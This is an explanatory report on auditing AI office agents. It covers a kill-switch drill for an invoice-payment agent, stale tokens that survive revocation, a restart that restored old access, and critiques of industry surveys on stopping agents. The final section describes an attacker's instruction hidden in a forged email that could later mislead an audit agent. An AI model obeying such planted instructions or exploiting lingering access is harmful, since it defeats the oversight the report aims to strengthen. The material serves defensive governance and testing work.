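The auditor then checks the agent's permissions. The company withdrew the agent's right to change bank details after the forged email, and the settings page lists it as withdrawn. The auditor still asks an engineer to try changing a test supplier's bank details with the agent's credentials. The change goes through because an older token still has the right, and the security team revokes the token that day.

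Payments above €5,000 now need approval, and 2,400 have been made so far. The auditor draws a random sample of 60 from the bank's statements rather than the approval log, since a payment that bypassed approval might be missing from the log. She compares each payment with the order and the invoice, and checks that the approver had the authority to approve it. She could not have determined from the approvers' override rates whether their decisions were right.

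Two of the 60 payments have no approval. If the rest are similar, about 80 of the 2,400 went out unapproved, though the true number could plausibly be from 10 to 280. The cause is a setting that releases a payment if the approval screen fails to load.

### The stop drill

In *The Agentic Governance Gap*, Chatterjee (2026) recommends drills that simulate a misbehaving agent and measure how long it takes to stop the agent. He warns of kill switches that are documented but have never been used under realistic conditions. Bain calls an untested stop "a hope". Trading firms in the EU already have to test their kill switches in the annual validation under RTS 6, but most companies with office agents have no such duty.

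The manufacturer's auditor plans her drill with the chief operating officer and the head of security. The clerks, the security staff on duty and the finance director don't know about it. She sets up a false supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, so the company won't lose money if a payment goes through. She can call off the drill at any time. On a Friday afternoon, the monitoring software raises an alert that the agent is about to pay this supplier.

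| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The alert reaches the accounts team | – |
| 16:19 | A clerk opens it | 9 |
| 16:26 | The clerk presses "pause" | 7 |
| 16:27 | The agent's program pauses | 1 |
| 16:41 | The security team revokes the agent's credentials | 14 |
| 16:56 | The bank and the ledger both refuse a test request | 15 |

The dashboard showed "stopped" from 16:27, but the agent's token kept working for another 29 minutes. The auditor knew this because an engineer had been sending harmless requests with the token every minute. If the auditor had relied on the dashboard, she would have reported that stopping the agent took 17 minutes instead of 46.

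The clerk spent six of her seven minutes trying to reach her manager, although the company had authorised her to act alone. An auditor who only read the policy would have missed this. The company could save up to 14 minutes by making the pause button revoke the credentials, or up to 10 minutes by replacing its 15-minute tokens with five-minute ones.

The result applies to one Friday afternoon. A drill at night, when a deputy is on call, might take much longer, while an announced drill mostly measures how well people perform when they are ready. But staff who have been through several surprise drills may mistake a real alert for another test, and a company that has never used its switch could break something if it first tries it on a live agent. It makes sense to start with an announced drill on a test copy, hold surprise drills only once or twice a year, and not discipline anyone for a slow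 result.

### Testing the restart

The auditor also tests the decision to restart the agent. On Friday evening the finance director receives a request to turn it back on. The request gives the cause of the alert but leaves out the bank's confirmation that no suspicious payments are still queued. The auditor also has a purchasing manager phone the director to complain that suppliers are waiting. The director passes this part of the test by refusing to restart the agent until she has the confirmation.

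The confirmation arrives on Monday and she approves the restart. The auditor then checks the agent's permissions again and finds that the restore function has brought back the old token, which lets the agent change bank details. The company had criteria for deciding whether to restart the agent, but nobody had to check what access it would have afterwards.

The auditor reports these faults to management and to the board's audit committee. Management chooses the repairs, because if the auditor chose them, she would have to audit her own decisions the next year. She returns after three months to repeat the tests that failed.

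### Surveys of how many companies can stop an agent

Several surveys suggest that many companies would do badly in such a drill, but their figures are less precise than they look. The most detailed is Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). Kiteworks sells software for controlling and recording access to sensitive data, so it benefits if companies feel vulnerable. It worked with the research firm Centiment to survey 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026. Half were in the EU or the UK, and nearly all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

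The report gives two figures for the share of organisations with an AI kill switch, 30% and 21%. According to a note, the 30% have a formal, documented ability to terminate an agent on demand. The 21% figure appears elsewhere, where the report treats the other 79% as having no automated way to do so. The two figures may measure different things, but the report uses "kill switch" for both and doesn't reconcile them.

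Kiteworks' blog post *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) instead described the 79% as organisations without a "tested" kill switch, and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* repeated that description. It fits poorly with the finding that only 23% of organisations with AI in production said they had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. Only 64% of the organisations had AI in production, so if just 21% of all organisations had a tested switch, at least two-thirds of those with AI in production would lack one.

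The survey figures also include organisations without AI in production, which make the shortage look worse because they have less need for a switch. At most, about 47% of the surveyed organisations with AI in production have a switch, and the share would be that high only if all of the 30% with a switch had AI in production.

Kiteworks also claims that the gap has widened since it forecast that 60% would lack a kill switch. That forecast appeared in its December 2025 report, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, which was based on 225 other respondents. The later figure is higher, whether 70% or 79%, but the change could reflect who answered and how they understood the question. The two surveys can't show that any company lost a control it once had.

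The figures on audit trails have similar problems. The report puts the share of organisations that can't produce a complete AI audit record within one business day at 73% in one place and 50% in another. According to the report, 74% can't log which model version produced an output, which would leave a gap in the second row of the payment table. Kiteworks itself points out that 33% of respondents claimed to send AI access logs to a central system, while only 29% said they generated such logs. It also discloses using AI to analyse the data and help write the report. Some respondents may not have known the answers, since 41% couldn't name the standard or framework their organisation is audited against without asking a colleague.

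The market research company IDC says in *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and 35% can't shut down a rogue agent. The article, by IDC's director of content marketing, doesn't give the number of respondents or the questions they were asked, and it promotes an IDC research service.

IDC's 35% can't be compared with Kiteworks' 70%. An engineer may be able to end an agent's program at a company that has no formal, documented switch, and that company would count as prepared in only one of the two surveys. The Wolters Kluwer survey of US banks isn't comparable with either, because its respondents said where they felt least prepared. None of the surveys measured how long it takes to stop an agent, so a company learns more about its own readiness from one drill than from all the surveys.

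### Is internal audit independent enough?

Internal auditors are well placed to run drills because they know the company's systems, can arrive unannounced and don't operate the agents they examine. An outside certifier who visits once a year would probably not have discovered that the clerk was phoning her manager.

But internal auditors work for the company they audit, and management can influence their budget and careers even when they report to the board. They may also lack the technical skill to test a token or a gateway. It is also risky for staff who should monitor an agent to help design it. Bain recommends placing a first-line risk specialist in each important AI project and having second-line staff set standards and observe the work from early on. This should catch more faults before launch, but a compliance officer who has spent six months with a project may be reluctant to call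 it unsafe, so internal audit should stay out of the design.

Outside auditors aren't fully independent either, because the company usually chooses and pays them. Illinois has tried to limit this problem with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026. The act makes Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

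The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every year they must hire an auditor with proven competence in the safety of such models. The developer and auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs a report on the developer's compliance, internal controls and governance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

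The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law's requirements for its safety framework, which the developer writes. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. But the developer sets the thresholds, so an audit could find full compliance with a weak framework. ISO certification has a similar limit, because companies choose what they measure.

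The Illinois audit duty doesn't apply to a manufacturer that buys an invoice agent. Internal audit is probably independent enough for such an agent, because the company bears most of the loss when an attempt to stop it fails, and so has good reason to want an accurate audit. The case for an outside auditor is stronger when a failure would hurt other people, such as job applicants or borrowers, and the company would save money by not finding the fault.

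### When auditors use agents themselves

Compliance and audit teams can use agents too, for example to read thousands of log entries and flag unusual ones. In the invoice case, the auditor checked 60 of the 2,400 payments that needed approval. An agent could have checked them all and would probably have found more of the unapproved ones, and the auditor could have spent her time on the drill.

The audit team's agent can be misled by the evidence it reads. If the audit trail keeps the forged email, it also keeps any instruction the attacker hid in it, and the audit agent could read that instruction months later. If the audit agent runs on the same model as the agent it audits, it may also make the same mistake. The audit agent should therefore have read-only access, and auditors should manually check a random sample of the payments it did not flag.

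These agents belong in the company's inventory, with an owner and a tested way to stop them, like any others. Internal audit can examine the compliance team's agents but not its own. The IIA's standards require someone from outside the organisation to assess internal audit at least every five years. That is far too seldom for software that may change every few months. The board's audit committee could hire an outside reviewer to test the audit agent on logs with known faults each time its model changes. Between reviews, the security team should be able to revoke the agent's access, but it should tell the audit committee whenever it does, so that the team can't use a stop to block an audit of its own work.
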